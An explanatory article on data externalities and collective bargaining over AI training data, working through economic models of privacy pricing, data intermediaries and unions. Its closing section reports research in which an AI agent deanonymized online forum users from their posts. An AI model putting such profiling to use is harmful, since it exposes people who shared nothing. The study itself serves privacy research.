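# Data externalities and collective bargaining over AI training data

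## What is a data externality, and who bargains over training data?

A data externality is an effect of one person's data sharing on people who were not party to the exchange. If a botanical illustrator lets a company train an image model on her drawings, the model can copy her, but it also improves at drawing plants in general. Other botanical illustrators do that for a living, and they did not agree to the training. Conversations can also reveal information about people who did not share them. A company that trains a chatbot on the messages of a thousand nurses can guess fairly well what the next nurse will ask, even if she shares nothing with it.

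If a company can learn most of what it needs about a person or a craft from other people, it has little reason to pay any one person much for their data. Since the 2010s, economists, lawyers and campaigners have proposed that people bargain over their data together, much as workers bargain over wages. With the arrival of generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or code), these proposals now also target frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models.

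### The basic terms

Economists first defined the externality in terms of prediction. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) traces it to the fact that one person's data help predict how others will behave, which can lower what an intermediary pays for the data. A related quantity, leaked information, is how much all the data a firm holds, including other people's, reduce its error in estimating a person. Imitation fits the predictive definition only loosely, because a firm can compete with an illustrator without knowing anything about her.

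The effect on others can be good, bad or both. *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023), a report for the non-profit RadicalxChange Foundation, uses the example of a genetic test. The customer learns about her ancestry, but her relatives may have preferred to keep theirs private. Medical researchers gain a sample that could help strangers with the same disease, but insurers could use the same sample to discriminate against those strangers. The balance of good and harm depends on which of these people are counted, so the price the customer and company agree on is a poor guide to it.

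Data is also nonrival, which means many firms can use it at once without using it up. A newspaper, for example, can license the same archive to three developers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) that most licences are non-exclusive. They add that overuse can still spoil data, for instance when benchmark questions leak into training sets.

Monopsony power is a dominant buyer's power to push down the price it pays. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals and found that OpenAI was a buyer in 24. OpenAI is therefore well short of being the only buyer, though an individual who faces one platform's standard terms may feel little difference.

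A party's outside option is what it gets if bargaining fails, and a better outside option strengthens its position. A developer has a good outside option if it can use other data or take the same data without a licence. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this point to publishers, who may have little power if the whole industry can forgo licensing. Better methods of valuing data would make publishers' contribution easier to see but would not correct that imbalance.

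The marginal contribution of a person's or group's data is how much worse a model would be without it. If $v(N)$ is the model's quality with everyone's data, and $v(N \setminus G)$ is its quality without the data of group $G$, the group's marginal contribution is $v(N) - v(N \setminus G)$. Suppose a model needs the work of any 200 out of 1,000 botanical illustrators to draw plants well, and gains nothing from more. Removing any one illustrator's work leaves the model just as good, so each illustrator's marginal contribution is zero. If 801 illustrators' work is removed, it can no longer draw plants well. Much of the economic case for collective bargaining rests on this difference between individual and group contributions, although it will be less clear-cut in real models. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about copyright, that in AI training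 the thing worth bargaining over is often a whole corpus, or access to it, and seldom a single work.

### How developers obtain human data

OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.6* system card lists its data sources as the public internet, partnerships with third parties, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Counting users and paid trainers separately gives four channels, and the people behind the data have different bargaining power with the developer in each.

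Developers scrape the public web with crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. The people who write these pages seldom deal with the developer, but site owners have some leverage. In its training-content summary for *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it crawled the web from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers respect paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs, and it points site owners to instructions for blocking them. A newspaper can therefore put up a paywall and offer to lower it for a fee or a promise about permitted uses, but a person who spent ten years posting recipes on somebody else's forum cannot. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how creative works available online can be used this way for commercial training without the usual means of control or payment. Authors could still act through a common body to ask developers to report whose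 work they used and to delete copies. Developers already publish general summaries of training content under the EU's AI Act, but most authors cannot learn from a list of content types and prominent domains whether their own work is in the training data.

Licences for archives are negotiated, usually between a developer and an aggregator such as a publisher, a social platform or a picture library. The two sides bargain over price, duration, exclusivity and the right to display the material. The aggregator's contributors mostly take no part. Only six of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. Jia and colleagues report that Reddit had taken in $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed nothing on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas selected deals differently and report a higher proportion,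 with seven of 24 major deals paying the original creators. Both counts depend on what companies chose to announce, and 57 of the 73 deals have no public price.

A rightholder's bargaining position also depends on what the developer cannot get elsewhere. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* that its partnerships may cover display rights and non-public material such as archives and metadata, and that it does not pursue them solely for publicly available data. A publisher whose whole output is already on the open web seems to have little to offer on those terms. A publisher's journalists can also bargain with it over their share of whatever it earns, as unionised journalists at *Le Monde* did.

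Chatbot users at least have a contract with the developer, but the developer writes it. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. If they allow it, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years; otherwise, the existing 30-day limit still applies. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic previously trained on such chats only if users opted in, but now may do so unless they opt out. The change does not apply to customers on commercial terms, such as companies that buy Claude for Work.

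An individual user can agree to have their chats used for training, refuse, or leave the service, while a body acting for several million users could bargain over the default setting, how long data is kept, or a discount for those who agree. It could also ask what should happen to a model that has already learned from a chat the user later deletes. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training, but that promise leaves this question open.

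Developers also pay experts to produce new data. Mercor, a company that connects AI laboratories with specialists, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Prices typically consist of the expert's hourly rate plus a platform fee. These workers can bargain directly over pay, and in principle over credit and the reuse of their work in later models. A specialist with a practice to return to probably has a better outside option than someone who does small online tasks. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, cites an experiment in which economists randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. The elasticity of labour supply was well below one, so a buyer who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose much less than 10 per cent of the work. Good pay does not remove the externality, because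 a radiologist's well-paid explanations may still help a model do work that other radiologists sell.

### Who could do the bargaining

A data intermediary is any body that holds, manages or negotiates over data for many people. The names for the different kinds are not settled. In *Data protection beyond data rights*, Duncan (2023) compared data trusts, cooperatives and unions as their founders describe them and found that they overlap, so the table describes the typical form of each. It also includes two older institutions, the collective management organisation, which bargains over creative works, and the labour union, which bargains over employment.

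| Form | Who owns or runs it | Whom it owes duties to | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees | The beneficiaries, or a stated public purpose | Data, or rights over data, within the terms of the trust |
| Data union | Members, through representatives | Its members | Access to members' pooled data or data rights, so far as members have granted it |
| Data cooperative | Members, who own it jointly and govern it by vote | Its members | The data that members put in, and sometimes the service that collects it |
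| Collective management organisation | Usually its member rightholders | The rightholders it represents | Licences for copyrighted works |
| Labour union | Members, through elected officers | The workers it represents | The collective withdrawal of labour; normally no data |

A trust in the strict sense comes from English common law, where a trustee manages assets for a named beneficiary and answers for misusing them. Some projects call themselves trusts without accepting this duty. Duncan reports that Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, two leading advocates of data trusts, suspected the word was partly marketing. Even a faithful trustee has difficulty when beneficiaries disagree, for example when half want the highest price and half want no sale. A cooperative settles such disagreements by vote. *Data Cooperatives* (2019), a paper from MIT, proposed that credit unions, which are member-owned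 banks, act as data cooperatives because they already owe their members a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in another's interest) over sensitive information.

Data unions model themselves on organised labour, and *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) draws the same comparison for cooperatives. But a labour union bargains for people who have an employer, and it can stop work without holding any data. The 2023 agreement between studios and the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, limits how studios may use AI on the job, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that it left unresolved whether studios may train models on the writers' work. A data union would have to bargain over that question on behalf of people who are not employees.

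Collective management organisations license copyrighted works for many rightholders and share out the fees, as music societies do for songs on the radio. The botanical illustrator could join one, but it would do little for the nurse, whose interest in her messages is mostly privacy. In some countries, the law allows an extended collective licence, which also covers rightholders who never joined but usually lets them opt out. A statutory levy goes further and replaces negotiation with a compulsory payment set by law.

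### From "data as labor" to mediators of individual data

The idea of paying people for their data reached a wide public with *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to the exchange of free services for free data. In 2018, Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, including Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, developed this objection into an economic programme. They argued that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that firms collect. Treating data as labour would mean recognising that users produce it and should be paid for it, which would give them an incentive to produce more and better data.

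The programme depends on additional data being quite valuable. The paper acknowledges the objection that, in estimating any fixed quantity, each further observation soon adds very little. It responds that larger datasets let machine learning take on harder and more valuable tasks, so returns may fall slowly or even rise. This is a reasonable argument for data in bulk, but a single user still has nothing scarce to sell. The paper therefore turns to countervailing power, which could come from rival companies, from government, or from a "data labor union" that controls access to its members' data and can call a strike. It suggests that Microsoft, where Lanier and Weyl both worked, might gain from a change that would cost Facebook and Google a lot.

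Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner also called for data unions in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). That year, Lanier and Weyl proposed mediators of individual data, organisations that would stand between people and the companies that want their data. In 2020, RadicalxChange published a draft framework, the Data Freedom Act, under which a regulator would oversee similar bodies called "data coalitions". *Community by Design* (2025) groups mediators of individual data with data unions, trusts and cooperatives as different names for bodies through which the creators of data could bargain collectively.

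Freedman (2023), in *Data Unions*, argues that payment could lead people to hand over still more data, and proposes elected unions that negotiate over permitted uses rather than pay. The externality is a good reason to take this proposal seriously, because paying one twenty-year-old does nothing for the other twenty-year-olds about whom the platform can now make better predictions. It is a weaker reason in the illustrators' case, because they largely lose income, and payment could make up some of that loss.

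Later proposals have had to account for models that developers have already trained on most of the public web. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* emphasizes producing new, non-public datasets that a "trusted data intermediary" controls from the start, because a group has more leverage over data that nobody has copied yet. The Institute for Family Studies' *Toward Associational Data Rights*, from August 2026, draws instead on the law that made labour unions effective. It proposes Data Rights Associations that would owe duties to their members. Technology companies would have to bargain with these associations in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would step in when talks fail.

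## Why does one person's sharing lower the price of another's data?

If a company can already guess most of a nurse's messages from those of other nurses, she protects little privacy by refusing to sell her own. She might then accept a small payment even though she values her privacy highly. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model of this effect and uses it to work out when a market for data is worse than no market.

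One person's data can also expose another person directly, without any prediction. In slides from 2021, Acemoglu and colleagues give Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, as an extreme case. After 270,000 Facebook users downloaded an app, the firm obtained useful information about some 50 million others. The model represents both direct exposure and prediction as correlation.

### The model

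One platform faces $n$ users. Each user $i$ has a type $X_i$, a number the platform would like to know, such as the most she would pay for a subscription. The types follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $X_i$. Her personal data, such as her purchase history, are a noisy version of her type, $S_i = X_i + Z_i$, where the noise $Z_i$ has variance 1 and is independent of other users' noise.

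Before it has any data, the platform's mean squared error in estimating $X_i$ is simply $\sigma_i^2$. Leaked information $I_i$ is the fall in that error once the platform has bought data:

$$I_i = \sigma_i^2 - \text{(mean squared error of the best estimate of } X_i).$$

The platform earns 1 for each unit of leaked information, perhaps through better advertising or personalised prices. User $i$ loses $v_i$ per unit, the value she puts on privacy. If nobody's data revealed anything about anybody else, prices would lead to an efficient outcome. Only users with $v_i$ below 1 would sell, since the platform gains more than they lose.

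The platform moves first and makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in cash or in the form of a service. The users then decide, all at once, whether to sell. A user who sells gets $p_i - v_i I_i(\text{sell})$. A user who refuses gets $-v_i I_i(\text{refuse})$, which is below zero if other people's data have already exposed her. As she cannot make a counter-offer, the platform pays just enough to make her indifferent:

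$$p_i = v_i\,[\,I_i(\text{sell}) - I_i(\text{refuse})\,].$$

The price therefore covers only the extra leakage from her own data. Nobody compensates her for what the others gave away.

### Why the price falls as others sell

Let $r$ be the uncertainty about a user that remains after the platform has seen everyone else's data. Her own record then has variance $r + 1$, of which $r$ comes from her type and 1 from noise. The best estimate treats a fraction $r/(1+r)$ of the record as real, and this removes the same fraction of the remaining uncertainty. The extra leakage is $r \times r/(1+r)$, so

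$$p = v\,\frac{r^2}{1+r}.$$

This price rises with the remaining uncertainty $r$, and other people's sales can only reduce $r$. Leaked information is therefore submodular, meaning each person's data add less when the platform already has more data from others. When $r$ is small, the price is roughly $v r^2$, so halving $r$ cuts the price to about a quarter.

The formula gives the following prices, as multiples of $v$, for groups in which every type has variance 1 and every pair of users has the same correlation.

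| Correlation between users | No other sellers | 1 other | 10 others | 100 others | Limit with very many others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.234 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

The price does not fall to zero, because each person differs from everyone else in ways that only her own data reveal. At a correlation of 0.5, a seller can still get a third of what a lone seller would get, but at 0.9 she gets less than 2 per cent. The platform's total spending can also fall. At a correlation of 0.9, it pays eleven sellers $0.36v$ in total, less than the $0.5v$ it would pay a lone seller.

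### Two users, step by step

Take two users with variance 1, the same value of privacy $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If only user 2 sells, her data leak $\rho^2/2$ about user 1, so the uncertainty that remains about user 1 is $r = 1 - \rho^2/2$. Substituting this into the price formula gives

$$p = v\,\frac{(1-\rho^2/2)^2}{2-\rho^2/2} = v\,\frac{(2-\rho^2)^2}{2(4-\rho^2)}.$$

That is $0.50v$ at $\rho = 0$, $0.41v$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and $0.22v$ at $\rho = 0.9$. Now let $\rho = 0.9$ and $v = 2$, so both users value their privacy at twice what the platform would gain by invading it.

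1. The other user's data leak $0.81/2 = 0.405$ about each user, and her own data add 0.222. Total leakage about each is 0.627.
2. The platform pays each user $2 \times 0.222 = 0.444$.
3. Each user loses $2 \times 0.627 = 1.254$ in privacy. After the payment she is 0.81 worse off than if the market did not exist.
4. The platform gains $2 \times 0.627 = 1.254$ from the information and pays out 0.888, which leaves a profit of about 0.37.
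5. Total surplus is $0.37 - 0.81 - 0.81$, or about $-1.25$.

Neither user would gain by refusing alone. If user 1 refuses while user 2 sells, user 1 still loses $2 \times 0.405 = 0.81$, the same amount she loses by selling.

In this example, the platform can make money only by buying from both users. One user's data alone would cost it 1.00 and bring in 0.905, while both users' data cost 0.888 and bring in 1.254. Acemoglu and colleagues show that buying from two users costs less than buying from one whenever $\rho^2$ is above about 0.72, a correlation of roughly 0.85. The platform stops buying once $v$ exceeds $4/(2-\rho^2)^2$, which is 2.82 here. Two users with $v = 3$ would therefore keep their data and lose nothing, while two users with $v = 2$ lose 0.81 each.

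The low price can also mislead observers about how much people value privacy. An economist who saw users accept 0.444 and overlooked the correlation would divide by 0.5 and conclude that $v$ was about 0.89. The sale would look efficient because 0.89 is below 1, but the true $v$ is 2. In this model, people's willingness to hand over data for very little is very weak evidence that they do not care much about privacy, though it has often been used as such.

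A second outcome is possible at the same prices. If user 2 refuses, user 1 would lose 1.00 in privacy by selling, so she would turn down 0.444 as well. Both users selling and both refusing are therefore stable outcomes, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the one it prefers. If both users instead refused whenever joint refusal was stable, the platform would have to pay one user 1.00, enough to make her sell whatever the other does, and pay the other 0.444. It would spend 1.444 on information worth 1.254, so it would not buy at all. Part of the users' loss thus comes from their inability to refuse together, and a collective body might help them do so.

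### When the market does more harm than good

Payments between the platform and users cancel out of social surplus, which is the sum of $(1-v_i)I_i$ over all users. Information about "low-value" users, with $v_i$ of 1 or less, raises the surplus or leaves it unchanged, while information about "high-value" users, with $v_i$ above 1, lowers it. Low-value users always sell their data in equilibrium.

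The market is efficient if every high-value user is uncorrelated with everyone else. Low-value users may still lower the price of each other's data, but this only changes how the gains are divided. If a high-value user is correlated with a low-value user, the market is inefficient whenever the high-value users care enough about privacy. They may refuse to sell and be exposed anyway, or give up and sell. The market can also fail when high-value users are correlated only with each other, as in the two-user example, but then it fails when they value privacy moderately, because the platform cannot afford to buy from people who value it very highly.

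An inefficient market may still be better than none. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore give a sufficient condition for closing the market to raise welfare. With $L$ for the low-value users and $H$ for the high-value users, it is

$$\sum_{i \in H}(v_i - 1)\,I_i(L) \;>\; \sum_{i \in L}(1 - v_i)\,I_i(L \cup H),$$

where the brackets after $I_i$ show whose data the platform holds. The left side is the least harm the market can do to high-value users, since the low-value users will sell in any case. The right side is the most good it can do through information about low-value users, if everybody sells. When the smallest possible harm exceeds the largest possible benefit, society would do better without the market.

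Their example has two communities of ten people. Everyone in the first has $v = 0.9$ and everyone in the second has some higher value $v_h$. All variances are 1 and the correlation within each community is 0.05. If $v_h = 5$ and the correlation between members of different communities is 0.056, the first community's data leak about 0.0128 units of information on each member of the second, for a net harm of at least $10 \times 4 \times 0.0128 \approx 0.51$. The benefit is at most $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.505 \approx 0.50$. The harm exceeds the benefit, so even a correlation this small between the communities is enough to justify closing the market.

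The example somewhat favours that conclusion, because at $v = 0.9$ a sale by the first community creates very little value. If its members had $v = 0.5$, the correlation between communities would have to be about 0.13. That is still low, but the case for closing a market depends on how much the market benefits willing sellers as well as how much it harms everyone else.

### Why competition may not help

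In the competitive version of the model, two platforms announce prices, and each user then chooses which to join and whether to sell her data. Users benefit more from a platform with more members. Each platform sees only its own members' data, so a user can reduce her exposure by joining the platform that people like her have not joined.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the result with two users who end up on different platforms. Suppose the correlation between the users' data is $\rho = 0.9$ and user 1 values privacy at $v = 0.5$. If user 2 has $v = 4$, a monopoly platform buys data only from user 1, but that data also reveals information about user 2. Total surplus is about $-0.97$, and separating the users raises it to 0.25 by preventing this exposure. If user 2 instead has $v = 0.5$, separation lowers surplus from 0.63 to 0.50, because neither platform can use one person's data to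 learn about the other.

In that second case, users are better off with competition, even though it reduces efficiency. Under monopoly, each receives 0.11 for her data and ends up 0.20 worse off than with no market. On separate platforms, each must receive at least 0.25, which covers her loss in full. Efficiency falls because the platforms lose information they would otherwise have obtained for almost nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that competition can push prices back up, but object that it can also split up users who would have been better served together on one large platform. When the benefits of a large platform are strong enough, an efficient outcome with everyone on one platform is possible even under competition.

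All of this depends on data staying with the firm the user gave them to, but data are nonrival, so a user can sell the same data to several buyers. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* models firms that collect personal data and resell them. If these firms offered generous payments, consumers would share with several of them, the resale price would fall, and the firms would lose money. The firms foresee this, so they offer little. When the buyers use the data to extract money from consumers, competition among intermediaries can lead to the same outcome as a monopoly. Competition helps an illustrator whose drawings are on the open web even less, since choosing one developer doesn't keep her work from the others.

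### Taxes and a trusted mediator

A personalised tax could in theory correct the market completely. The authorities would not tax people who ought to sell, and would set a prohibitive tax for people whose sales would do too much harm. But they would need to know how much each person values privacy and how each person's data relate to everyone else's, and a government holding that information would itself pose some privacy risk.

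A uniform tax on every sale is easier to run. In the two-user example with $v = 2$, a tax of 0.19 per sale would eliminate the platform's profit, stop the trade and prevent the social loss of 1.25. But where the market does more good than harm, a uniform tax may also block worthwhile sales, and nothing in the model guarantees an improvement.

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a mediator. All users give their data to a trusted third party, which removes whatever the sellers' records reveal about people who do not want to sell, and passes on only the result. They call this decorrelation. If $S$ is the list of everyone's records and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances of their types, the mediator computes $\tilde{S} = \Sigma^{-1}S$. With two users of variance 1, user 1's transformed record is

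$$\tilde{S}_1 = \frac{S_1 - \rho S_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The mediator subtracts just enough of user 2's record to leave a remainder uncorrelated with user 2's type. If user 2 refuses to sell, the platform now learns nothing about her, so it has to pay each seller for everything it learns about that seller. In the example with $\rho = 0.9$ and $v = 2$, the platform would no longer buy from either user, and surplus would rise from $-1.25$ to zero.

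Decorrelation can reduce the leakage about sellers, a drawback that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook when they conclude that it never lowers surplus. They state that this leakage is unchanged, which is true if everyone sells. If only user 1 sells, however, a direct calculation gives a leakage about her of $(1-\rho^2)^2/2$, compared with $1/2$ in the ordinary market. At $\rho = 0.9$ it falls from 0.5 to 0.018, because nearly everything her record reveals about her also reveals something about user 2.

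This can make the mediator worse than the ordinary market. For example, when $\rho = 0.5$ and $v$ is 0.5 for user 1 and 1.5 for user 2, only user 1 sells in either case. The surplus is $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.125 \approx 0.19$ in the ordinary market and $0.5 \times 0.28 \approx 0.14$ in the mediated one, because user 2's small gain in privacy is worth less than the surplus lost on user 1's data. Surplus with the mediator still never falls below zero, so the mediator is at least as good as closing the market.

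Trust is a harder problem, because the mediator needs everyone's data, including data from the people who least want to share it. It cannot subtract a record it does not have. Acemoglu and colleagues say the scheme works only if the mediator is fully reliable, and they leave open how to ensure that. The platform itself would be a poor mediator. Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?*, find that platforms have an incentive to choose data architectures that differ from the ones best for users. Some of the designs platforms prefer tie one person's privacy to other people's choices and leave users much worse off.

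Other remedies would leave the data where they are and restrict what companies can infer from them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting users decide whether a platform may use other people's data to target them. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) studies a similar right that lets each customer veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price, and finds that it does better than either a ban on disclosure or no regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that the remedy has to act on inference. It lists limiting what data may be used for, collecting less data, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record changes the results much. Differential privacy seems the weakest of these here, because it limits what a company can learn from the nurse's own messages but still lets the company detect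 a pattern that appears in a thousand other nurses' messages.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the correlations. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, and similar results hold if the platform and the users are unsure of the correlations but agree on how likely each possibility is. Real users probably know even less. In the two-user example, a person who had never thought about correlation would ask for 1.00 instead of 0.444, and the platform would not buy at that price. The mechanism works only if people believe that refusing is pointless. Many may well vaguely believe this, but the model doesn't show how many do, and people may give their data to free services for other reasons.

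Submodularity is a strong assumption, because people's data can be complements as well as substitutes. *The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) considers a firm that wants to learn about any uncertain fact, without assuming normal distributions. If any $n-1$ people's data already reveal everything, the firm can buy all the data for nothing. But suppose a platform wants to know whether a buyer and a seller will suit each other, and each of them is one of two types with equal probability. The platform needs both types to determine the match and learns nothing about it from one alone. Each person's data are then essential, so the platform must compensate each for her full loss. Training data probably contain some of both kinds. A thousandth drawing of a common daisy is close to a substitute for the others, but a set of scans and the matching diagnoses may be worth little separately.

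Ichihashi also lets the firm choose what information to buy. The firm can then collect more data and arrange its purchases so that people's data substitute for one another, which lowers the price. This suggests that a buyer can partly control how correlated the data are. The most profitable plan leaves every consumer worse off than if the firm had collected nothing.

The only harm in the Acemoglu model is loss of privacy, which grows in proportion to the information leaked. In practice the harm may come in jumps. In Sun's example, an insurer charges a customer 3 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she values cover highly, and 1 otherwise. If other people's records move its estimate from 0.30 to 0.35, her premium triples. A move from 0.50 to 0.80 would leave her premium unchanged, and a drop from above the threshold to below it would lower her premium. If insurers were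 perfectly competitive, the effect would disappear, because their prices would not depend on what they believed about her.

The pricing argument also seems to apply to botanical illustrators, although they stand to lose commissions more than privacy. An illustrator who expects the model to draw plants well with or without her work loses almost nothing more by selling it, so she will accept a price near zero. Ichihashi's version fits this case more naturally, since the "uncertain fact" could be how to draw a plant, and each person's payoff can depend on how well the firm learns it. The remedies fit less well. If a mediator removed what one illustrator's drawings have in common with another's, it would also remove much of what the developer wants to buy, and there is no prediction about the second illustrator for her to veto.

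Finally, the platform's profit counts as a benefit to society in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this assumes the profit does not come at the expense of other businesses, and that their findings of inefficiency would be stronger without this assumption. It matters most for markets that are efficient in the model. At $\rho = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$, total surplus is 0.63, but each user is 0.20 worse off and the platform takes 1.03. No user in the monopoly model gains from the market. With no correlation, the platform's take-it-or-leave-it offer pays her exactly what she loses, and with correlation, she ends up worse off. If some of a developer's revenue is money that clients used to pay illustrators, that part is a transfer, and counting it as new value would make the market look better than it is.

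## Who gains and who loses from shared data as models improve?

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, other people's data can harm a user but never help her. Yet drivers who share their location with a map service help other drivers avoid traffic jams. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, data externalities can be good or bad, depending on what people's data have in common and who gets to use them.

### When other people's data help

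Their model has many consumers, one seller, and a data intermediary that buys the consumers' data and sells it to the seller. Each consumer has only a rough idea of what the product is worth to her. Her true value is $w_i$, with variance 1, and her impression of it is $s_i = w_i + \sigma e_i$, where $e_i$ is an error and $\sigma$ sets its size. The intermediary passes everyone's impressions to the seller and back to all the consumers. Each consumer can then buy more sensibly, but the seller also learns how much to charge her.

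Let $G$ be the share of the variation in $w_i$ that a set of data explains. The externality on a consumer is the effect on her when everyone else shares and she does not:

$$DE_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,G(\text{all}) - G(\text{own})\,] - \tfrac{3}{8}\,G(\text{others}).$$

The first term is her gain from knowing her own value better. The second is her loss from the seller's better-informed prices.

Bergemann and colleagues contrast two cases. Under "common preferences", everyone values the product equally but makes independent errors in judging that value, as might happen with a new technology that few people understand yet. The seller can then estimate almost exactly what a given consumer would pay by averaging other people's impressions. Under "common experience", people's values are independent but they all make the same error. Patients may differ in how much they need a therapy, for example,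 but share the same exaggerated idea of the risk. The seller can't learn how much a patient needs the therapy from other patients' data, but the patient can use those data to remove the shared error from her own impression.

With very many consumers and normal distributions, the formula gives these externalities:

| | Her own impression explains half the variation | Her own impression explains a tenth |
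|---|---|---|
| Common preferences | −0.125 | +0.075 |
| Common experience | +0.250 | +0.450 |

The externality is always positive under common experience, but under common preferences it is positive only if a person's own impression explains less than a quarter of the variation, so that she has a lot to learn from others.

The market can prevent beneficial data sharing and allow harmful sharing. Under common experience, the seller would pay about 0.25 for each consumer's data, but each consumer would want 0.375 for it, because nobody else's data can replace hers. The intermediary therefore cannot profit, even when sharing would benefit consumers. Under common preferences, the seller still pays about 0.25 per consumer, but each consumer accepts almost nothing, so the trade goes ahead even when it harms them.

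### Why each person's pay shrinks

As in the price formula of Acemoglu and colleagues, the intermediary pays a consumer only for what her data add to everyone else's. With common preferences and $\sigma = 1$, its revenue grows with the number of consumers, but its total payment for data falls. With 10 consumers, it collects 2.27 from the seller and pays the consumers 0.034 in total. With 100 consumers, it collects 24.75 and pays them 0.0037 in total.

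People usually differ more than this, and a consumer with unusual tastes can charge for the part of her data that nobody else can supply, provided the data carry her name. Bergemann and colleagues show that her pay then stays above a fixed floor however many others sell their data. But they also show that the intermediary earns more by removing the names, at least when consumers look alike to the seller beforehand. The seller pays less for anonymous data because it can no longer set personal prices, but the payment consumers demand falls by more. Each person's pay for anonymous data goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, and total pay to all consumers stays below a fixed limit.

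Anonymity therefore protects consumers from personalized prices but leaves each of them with nothing to charge for. Training a generative model seems closer to the anonymous case. A developer training on botanical illustrations, for example, mostly wants the model to learn how people draw plants and rarely cares who drew them. An illustrator whose clients ask for her style by name may be an exception.

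The result does not depend much on the intermediary getting the outcome it prefers. If it must approach consumers one at a time and persuade each to sell regardless of what later consumers do, its total payments can keep growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of consumers. These payments are still tiny compared with revenue, which grows in proportion to that number.

### Data that firms keep to themselves

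The worry so far has been that firms get data too cheaply and use too much of it, but Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, worry that firms use too little of each other's data. Suppose hospitals train software to recognise skin cancer from labelled images. If each hospital uses only its own patients' images, every hospital gets a worse tool than if they all used all the images, which they could do because the images are nonrival. But firms hoard their data because selling it may help a competitor replace them.

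In their 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti quantify the gains and losses from shared data in an example economy. They measure welfare as a percentage of the best achievable level, counting both consumption and privacy.

| Who controls the data | Share of data that other firms can use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
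| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

Firms that own data use all of it themselves, while consumers who owned it would let them use only 49 per cent. Firms that own data use too much of it themselves and share too little with other firms. Consumer ownership works better because consumers weigh their privacy against the price and, with no business to protect, sell to every firm that will pay.

Jones and Tonetti present the figures as an illustration, and welfare under a ban is very low because of how much production gains from pooled data in their model. They also leave out firms that use data to charge people more, and they assume that one person's data reveals nothing about anyone else. Including those effects would make consumer ownership look less attractive, because each consumer would ignore the harm that selling her data did to others.

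They assume that a consumer cannot promise to sell to only one firm, but a data union probably could. A developer might pay the union well to keep the data from competitors, and the union's members would then be hoarding data for the same reason that firms do.

### Inference about people who shared nothing

A person who shares nothing can still appear in other people's data. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect such information. It distinguishes records that involve several people, such as group photos and shared calendars, from correlations between people, such as the tendency of friends to resemble each other and the genes that relatives share.

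Language models make it easier to infer personal information from public posts and anonymized chat logs. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes how they have made it practical to profile people on a large scale from their scattered public posts, which used to take too much expertise. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed names and every explicit personal disclosure from chat logs, but a model could still infer sensitive demographic traits from the style of what remained. It can do this only because it learned from many other people's writing which styles go with which traits. A nurse who never mentions her age in a chat therefore depends partly on other people's discretion to keep it private.

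*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can identify people from their online posts. One test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A separate test matched accounts against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. A method built on language models found 45.1 per cent of the matches when tuned to be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method.

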